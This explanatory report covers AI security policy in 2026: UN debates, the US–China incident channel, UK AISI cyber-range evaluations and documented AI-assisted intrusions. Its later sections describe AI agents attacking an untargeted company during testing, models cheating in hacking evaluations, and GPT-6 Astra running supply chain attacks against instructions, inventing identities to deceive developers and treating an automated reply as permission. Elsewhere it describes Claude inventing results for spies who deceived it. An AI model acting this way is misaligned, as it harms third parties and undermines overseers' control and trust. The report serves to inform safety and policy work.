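Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks an AI model could not replace the visiting team, because its instructions are still explicit knowledge and a novice cannot tell when they are wrong. She cites experiments in which AI-generated protocols contained critical errors. She also argues, according to George Mason University (2024), that new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, adds that delicate laboratory work depends on muscle memory and the senses, which people acquire from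 a mentor. More accurate models would weaken the argument about errors but not the one about hands-on skill. The proper way to test both is to run trials in which novices work in a laboratory with an AI model.

Automation poses a different challenge, because people don't need to learn work that a machine can do. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* argues that AI may not transform the danger but could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Standard equipment would reduce the local differences that caused such long delays at Stepnogorsk. Someone would still have to obtain the equipment, supply it and keep it running, or hire a commercial laboratory, which could refuse the job. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to strengthen these later obstacles now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic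 biology and tracking dangerous materials.

### Who gives the orders

People who hold this view often complain that talk of autonomous machines understates human responsibility. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides many important issues. Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra also reject the word in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), though they accept that AI poses risks. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, argues that governments, non-state actors and criminals can all use AI to do terrible damage, and that the software "need not be autonomous" for them to do so.

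The complaint extends to harms that are already common, such as fraudsters cloning the voices of relatives to ask for money and people making fake sexual images of classmates and colleagues. A review in the law journal Jotwell adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic measures is not an argument against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. It is hard to measure how much attention the more dramatic scenarios draw away from these harms. A government can work on both, but legislators have limited time.

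The complaint fits the 2025 extortion case, in which criminals chose what to use Claude for, better than the Hugging Face breach, which nobody ordered. Even in the breach, people set up the test and decided how well to contain it. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. This would make a human organisation responsible without requiring proof that anyone intended the harm.

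### What changed after the incidents of 2026

Two claims Narayanan and Kapoor made in the 2025 guide now look too confident. They wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it, and that controlling AI without solving alignment did not "even seem particularly hard". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being evaluated.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), the two authors admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly AI could get better at hacking because they underplayed *jaggedness*, its tendency to improve much faster at some tasks than at others. They now describe the control of agents as an unsolved problem. They think known methods would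 have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but that more capable agents will require further investment.

On cyberattacks, this brings them close to Bengio and Amodei. They single out hacking as an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously, and they think agents might soon make it widespread. Their concession about companies may matter more. In 2025 they expected control of AI to come mainly from market forces, because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be worth selling. They now want liability and standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They still reject the idea that a disobedient agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against specific dangers, including biological ones.

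They also think the incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually, while people still have time to respond. The agents attracted wide publicity and a fierce public reaction when they were far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. This is a reasonable reading of the known cases, but those are only the cases somebody detected, and an agent that covered its tracks well would be missing from the record.

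## The view that national capability and better defence matter more than global rules

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build defences against specific dangers. The US government says it wants much the same, and it opposes the global institutions that Guterres has asked for. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, put the American case to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He thought the UN should help countries share good practice and build their own expertise, and leave regulation to them.

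Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that defenders need capable AI of their own. Two months later, India complained to the Council about the export controls and licences that determine who gets such tools. Like Kratsios, both spoke about capability, but neither fully shares his view of global rules.

### The American case

The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump had dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all". Kratsios seemed to take the risks more seriously. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he said the United States had worked with leading AI companies to test new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and clarified which existing laws cover harmful uses. The US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, made a similar argument a week later.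 *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that he warned against overregulation and wanted government and industry to secure critical infrastructure together.

Kratsios's remark about understanding is partly about expertise. Most people who understand frontier models work at a few companies or government institutes, so a new global regulator would probably know less than the firms it supervised. Many governments would also have to agree before anyone could fix a bad rule. Separate national rules at least let countries see whose work best. This is a decent reason not to write detailed technical requirements into a treaty now, but a much weaker reason to reject common tests or incident reports, which would supply some of the understanding that Kratsios says is missing.

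An objection based on ignorance of AI would also apply to Congress, yet Kratsios does not object to Congress making rules. He told the Council that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. His deeper objection therefore seems to be about accountability, and it would remain even if everyone understood AI.

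He has been less relaxed about foreign rules in other settings. In January he told a House subcommittee that the administration was resisting global AI governance at the UN and the G7 and defending American companies against stifling foreign regulation (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). Other governments have less reason to value Washington's offer to respect their sovereignty if it also presses them to weaken their national laws.

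Russia also wants each state to set its own controls. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that any dialogue must be between governments and rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Consensus gives every participant a veto, as it has in the talks on autonomous weapons.

### Tools that defenders can run themselves

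Delangue bases his argument on what happened after OpenAI's agents breached his company, Hugging Face, in July. Its security team first tried to investigate with a frontier model from a leading US company, but the model's guardrails prevented this. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, in a version optimised by Nvidia, according to ECNS's *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (2026). GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and alter it. Delangue told the Council that his company had relied on a Chinese model because it faced fewer restrictions than comparable US tools.

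A defender has to show the model malicious code and ask what it does, and an attacker might send much the same request. Hugging Face said the restricted models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Delangue said that with an open model the company could do the work "without asking anyone's permission". He also argued that open tools are private and affordable for organisations around the world, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). A company that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send the records of a break-in to an outside supplier.

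The known facts support a smaller claim than Delangue's statement to the Council that "We defended ourselves with AI". *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times that cites Reuters, says GLM-5.2 analysed data from the hack. Such analysis helps a company understand an attack, which is different from stopping one. Using an open model also takes specialist staff, which Hugging Face had but a small hospital may not.

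David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, instead concluded from the case that American companies should stop restricting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Companies could also check defenders' identities in advance and refuse fewer of their requests, though defenders would still need permission.

Attackers can download open models too, but Delangue argues that they already use agents and ignore guardrails, so the restrictions mostly hinder defenders. This argument is fairly persuasive for hacking, where both sides need to find the same flaws. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, because a public health agency gains little from a model that would help a stranger make a pathogen. How much open models help each side also depends on how far they lag behind the best closed ones.

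Delangue has a commercial stake in this. Hugging Face distributes open models, and Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese ones make up 41% of its downloads. Nvidia, which now owns the company, sells the chips that run these models. But Delangue does not oppose all rules. *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (Goodtech, 2026), from a French site covering open-source software, reports that he called the concentration of powerful AI in a few companies the main danger and wanted a binding duty to publish the logs that escaped agents leave. Someone would have to enforce that duty on companies such as OpenAI.

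### India's objection

To defend itself, a government needs chips, models and people who can use them. According to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026), India's UN ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, told the Security Council on 24 November that it must address "technology denial" and the use of export controls and licensing for strategic advantage. He said countries of the Global South should not be mere consumers with no say in how others develop and regulate AI. Export rules may keep a poor country from buying what it needs to respond to the same dangers a rich one faces.

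Kratsios had tried to answer this in New Delhi in February. Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that he said Trump had repealed a Biden administration rule on AI exports that put India in a "second tier". He argued that no country could realistically build everything itself, that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available, and that the United States was willing to sell it.

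But buying a service from an American company doesn't give a country control over it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June the US government caused two of the most capable US models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. A foreign hospital that relied on either model for its security would have had to find another, while a downloaded open model would have kept working. Washington has also continued to tighten some controls. In November the Commerce Department increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

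Harish still supported international cooperation on technology governance, including through the UN, and called misuse of AI by terrorists "a matter of grave concern". Other governments share at least part of his complaint. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, more than 90 countries have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which came out of a summit India held in February and asks for wider access to AI resources as well as secure systems. Guterres told the November debate that most states had had little say in the technologies that would shape their futures. A global regulator might give them more say, or it might restrict exports even further. India's objection is therefore a reason to care about who writes the rules, and it counts at least as much against American policy as against a UN body.

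### Where China stands

Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But that week China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the Security Council for a consensus-based global governance system as soon as possible. It would include technical standards, better regulation and emergency response, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), which cites Politico.

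Fu accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, and warned that rival blocs would produce incompatible standards and endanger global security. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he wanted open-source development and legal regulation of the technology giants. China is closer to Guterres than to Kratsios on institutions, though it agrees with Delangue about open models.

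China's position suits its interests too. A norm of openness helps Chinese companies whose models are already popular abroad, and a consensus rule would let Beijing block anything it disliked. But China also regulates algorithms and training data at home and requires AI-generated content to be labelled. Its disagreement with Washington about global rules is real, even though both governments want to lead in AI.

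### When the harm starts abroad

Much national defence works wherever an attack comes from. A company can repair a flaw, block hostile traffic and restore its data from backups without knowing who the attacker is. But if the attack runs from servers in another country, the victim's government cannot seize them, read their logs or arrest the person who rented them. It can ask the other government for help or attack the servers itself, but the other government may treat an attack as aggression, and the servers may belong to an innocent firm. Meanwhile, an AI agent can keep trying, even if good defences limit the damage.

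US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, another country's models already threaten Americans. The US lead may help American defenders, but it gives the US government no say over what Chinese developers release. Common standards could give it some say, if China accepted and followed them.

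An epidemic is harder for a country to handle alone. A government can watch for unusual outbreaks, store medicines and prepare to make vaccines quickly. These measures are worth having even if AI never helps anyone make a pathogen, because epidemics also happen naturally. But most of them help only after people fall ill, and closing a border usually only delays a contagious disease. The best chance to prevent a deliberate epidemic is earlier, in the laboratory where someone makes the pathogen or at the companies that supply the materials, and these may be in another country.

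The Trump administration has partly accepted this. In September 2025 Trump pledged to promote a "trusted AI verification system" to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, according to a news item on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. It would be much less than a global regulator, but it would be an international check on what states do. It would also fit one of Amodei's proposals to the Council, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes as narrow agreements that every country can support.

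The national approach works best for elections. Countries already have election laws, and a global rule would require governments to agree on which persuasion is illegitimate. Fu asked technology companies to counter misinformation and hate speech. At the Council's first AI meeting, in 2023, the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. Either government could see the other's preferred rule as part of the threat. A country still needs help when a foreign state runs the campaign or a foreign company owns the platform, but it can ask for that help without a common code on political speech.

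### The US–China incident channel

Governments can also warn each other of danger without creating a regulator. After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Before the summit, officials had discussed a system for incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to a Reuters report in Arab News.

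The main benefit would be preventing a misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power network during a test, Beijing might reasonably think that the US government had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that it was unclear how either government could reassure the other in such a case. They may have little time to do so. A Microsoft vice-president told the Council in November that attackers can now turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack in less than 24 hours.

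A government can warn others about an AI incident only if it knows about it. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June. OpenAI told the government months later, in a message to a general email address, according to *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff. Sharing information this way doesn't require a global regulator, but it seems to require binding national rules.

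The two sides may also want different things from the channel. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, said the talks should settle which incidents countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. It also wanted more countries involved in AI governance, according to Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Bessent spoke of direct alerts and sharing good testing practice, and said there should be "no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

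Progress since September has been slow. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either government should do after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this. Even if both governments honour the agreement, it would not cover a criminal's AI agent or a company's AI test that goes wrong.

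The governments then set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site udn. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. Gilad Abiri was more ambitious in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned talks. He wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's exchange of testing practices could be a first step towards that. If both countries eventually required the same tests, they would have a common rule without a global regulator, though each would still need a way to know whether the other was enforcing it.

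## Can an AI system complete a cyberattack by itself in a test?

Amodei's call for common testing standards and Bessent's interest in sharing testing practice both depend on the assumption that a test can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it. The results of hacking tests changed quickly in 2026. In April an AI model took over a small, weakly defended simulated network without human guidance, which no model had done before. By December two newer models were taking over a much better protected simulated network in every run they completed. Neither network had a security team trying to stop the models.

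Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

### How a cyber range scores an intrusion

An intruder usually begins by surveying a network to learn which machines and services it has, then gains a foothold, often on a machine of little value. From there the intruder seeks wider permissions, moves to other machines, and eventually reaches the target data or controls. A failure at any stage can end the attack unless the intruder finds another route.

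A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can watch an AI agent attempt a cyberattack. AISI gives the agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and lets it work alone over many steps. The testers count how often it reaches the goal and, on some ranges, how many steps of the attack it completes in each attempt. They also limit how long it can keep trying by capping the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

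A cyber range covers the middle of a cyberattack, when the attacker has to plan, act and adapt. The testers choose the target beforehand, and the agent doesn't have to collect a ransom or keep a hospital offline at the end.

Simpler tests cover one skill at a time. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines, so a model that does well on these challenges could still fail to complete one.

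### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. The averages are only a rough guide, because some steps are probably much harder than others and an attacker who gets stuck at step 22 may have gained nothing of value.

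AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported two for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain differences of this size. A better sign of progress is that the newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in its office-computing section.

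Some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it offers little reassurance to people defending networks, because it means two companies had such a model.

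The Last Ones was an easy target, however. The agent started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the agent for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once someone had gained access. Many of the schools and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about may have networks roughly like this.

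### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers planted no route to the goal, so an agent had to find its own. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network also had stronger access controls and *endpoint protection*, software that watches individual machines for suspicious activity.

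Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

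The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These times do not support Guterres's warning that AI-enabled attacks can destroy infrastructure "in minutes", though the final, destructive step of a long intrusion might be that quick. The low cost is more worrying, because it would let a criminal with modest funds make many attempts.

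AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the network, design experiments to check them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges, which suggests that the models were doing more than following known procedures.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended, though no login credentials, so the result shows much less about breaking in from outside. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation.

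The models' own safeguards were also off. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Such protections matter for anyone using OpenAI's service, but much less for open-weight models, which users can alter. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

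The effects of other differences from a real company are harder to judge. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most organisations use. It also had no real users to make mistakes and no neglected old systems, both of which often help attackers. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

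### Getting past defenders

Zero Energy's endpoint protection worked automatically, and no person or AI responded to its alerts. In a well-run company, somebody might disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password during the attack, and the agent would have to find another route. Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and Zero Energy only partly meets that description.

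Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra, provides a little evidence about stealth. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averages 100% on short tasks in simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion, so the two models hardly differed on this skill, although they differed enormously on Zero Energy. With only 22 short tasks across the three skills, the test is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that models can get better at breaking into systems without improving equally at staying hidden.

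Irregular also tested longer operations in which the model had to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59%, up from 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This is the model's *time horizon* at 80% reliability.

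Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed about four times in five on tasks like AISI's that would take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may have spent much more or less time on them.

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the starting horizon. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months, which would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long after a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which would make the horizon nearly six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

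One reason for the uncertainty is that the test had few difficult tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, using only 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit AISI sets to keep models comparable. AISI allows up to 100 million on its ranges. If it lifts the limit on the shorter tasks, the success rates become too high to calculate a horizon, so its published figures understate what the models can do.

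The doubling times are less certain than they look, because few experts provided times for the longest tasks and the estimates are based on a small number of models. But leaving out any single model kept the 4.7-month estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from tests of general software work by METR, a research non-profit, which makes it less likely that the speed-up results only from AISI's choice of tasks. Still, the tasks are self-contained, so completing one that takes an expert 12 hours does not show that a model can work for that long inside a defended network.

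### Reproducing known flaws

CyberGym is a narrower benchmark of 1,507 tasks, each based on a known flaw in real software. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the vulnerable code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

This skill is useful to an attacker because organisations are often slow to install repairs, and a public description of a flaw can help the attacker exploit it before they do. It is just as useful to a programmer checking that a repair works. But a high score does not show that the agent could have found the flaw without the description. Triggering a flaw may also only crash a program, without giving the attacker control of the computer it runs on.

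Old flaws raise another problem, because a model may have read about them during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from ExploitBench, a different benchmark, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another published flaw and used that instead. Astra scored 100% overall, but OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the score.

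OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could not have memorized from its training data.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, to rate how well its models can hack. It first treated a model as "High" in February 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical", in *Path to Astra* (2026). That level requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

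A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's main evidence came from long tests in which its experts chose what Astra should attack and could supervise it, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra first compromised a browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one, and asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

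Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra met 86 of 226 attack objectives on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Some of Astra's successes used previously unknown flaws. But it failed all seven challenges in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra the source code of its targets and let it use up to 64 helper agents.

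The first condition requires "many" systems, and a browser and an operating system are rather few to meet it, so OpenAI may have erred on the side of caution. Three months later, Zero Energy provided more direct evidence on the second condition. AISI gave Astra only an objective, and the model worked out for itself how to reach it, although in a simulation and from a better starting position than AISI had planned.

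### Attacks outside the assignment

The models in all these tests were told to attack something, but AISI has also studied whether models go beyond their instructions. In July it reported that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues its goal by doing something that the instructions forbid or that lies outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 12.6% of tests.

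AISI then tested for a more serious version of this behaviour, a *supply chain attack*, which plants harmful code in software that other people use. It gave models a difficult security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so the agent could not reach anything real.

GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, but GPT-6 Astra's rate was 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI tested it before its release, with the cyber classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity switched off. The figure counts only completed attacks, so part of the increase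 may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. This is an improvement only if a person is there to answer. In the test, an automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Clearer instructions made attacks much less frequent. In earlier AISI tests reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% rate is well below the later 29.2%, so the frequency evidently depends a good deal on the set-up, and neither figure is a reliable guide to how often Astra would attack in ordinary use.

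Astra looked much safer than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. In one, based on the Hugging Face breach, the company placed a tempting but forbidden target beside a very hard task. Sol went after the target in 56% of runs and Astra never did. This is consistent with AISI's finding, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another. How obedient a model appears can therefore depend a lot on which temptation the testers choose.

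The biggest doubt about AISI's result is whether Astra believed the attack was real. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it rightly judged that nobody could be hurt, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. But a model can misjudge this. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies described parts of their environment as simulated, then acted outside their instructions on real systems.

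## Do AI systems attack real targets without direction?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability took part in an attack on a company nobody had told them to target. The attack was an accident, and it is the clearest case so far of a real attack without human direction. Spies and criminals have also handed much of their work to AI agents, but in the known cases people generally still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

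How much humans directed an attack depends mainly on who chose the target and who decided to continue once the agent had gained access. Evidence of this usually comes from the company whose model carried out the attack, because it holds the records. In a few cases, a victim or an outside investigator has confirmed part of the company's account.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run mostly without human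 intervention.

People still made the main decisions. They entered the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude surveyed the networks and looked for weaknesses by itself, but a person approved the break-in, the use of stolen passwords to get further, and the final choice of what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

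Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of its activity. At its peak, it carried out several operations a second. The estimate measures effort, so it is a poor guide to how much control people had. A person could do a tenth of the work and still decide at each stage whether to proceed. But an operator who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of machine work probably accepts most of the AI's recommendations.

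The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered the need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The account should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other investigators could look for, and it could see only the activity that passed through Claude. It also used the report to recommend AI for cyber defence, which it sells. But a company hoping to advertise Claude would be unlikely to reveal that spies had fooled the model or that it had made up results. The outline of the campaign is believable, but outsiders cannot check Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90%.

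Anthropic also says in the report that people directed the extortion operation of summer 2025 and were "very much still in the loop", although Claude chose which data to steal.

### Spies and criminals in 2026

Most people who misuse AI for hacking seem to want help with programming. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they coordinate AI agents, and no longer for their technical skill.

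Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated attacks, where it might once have only given advice. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence of how common this is.

A Russian espionage campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group behind it took mail records from at least eight organisations, the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. A person stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions, and nobody approved the individual steps of this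 rebuilding. People still set the campaign's targets and reviewed what the agents took.

Some outside evidence supports this account. Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, and Microsoft published its own report on one of the methods in July. This evidence helps confirm that the attacks took place, but it doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

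Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held data on tens of millions of passengers. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic does not confirm this. In one breach, they obtained access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

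It is harder to say who chose these victims. Criminals of this kind run automated searches for exposed passwords and unpatched systems, then attack whatever they find. A person starts the search without a particular company in mind. This is closer to autonomous misuse than GTG-1002 was, although such searches are older than AI agents. Agents add the ability to quickly make sense of an unfamiliar network and continue the attack.

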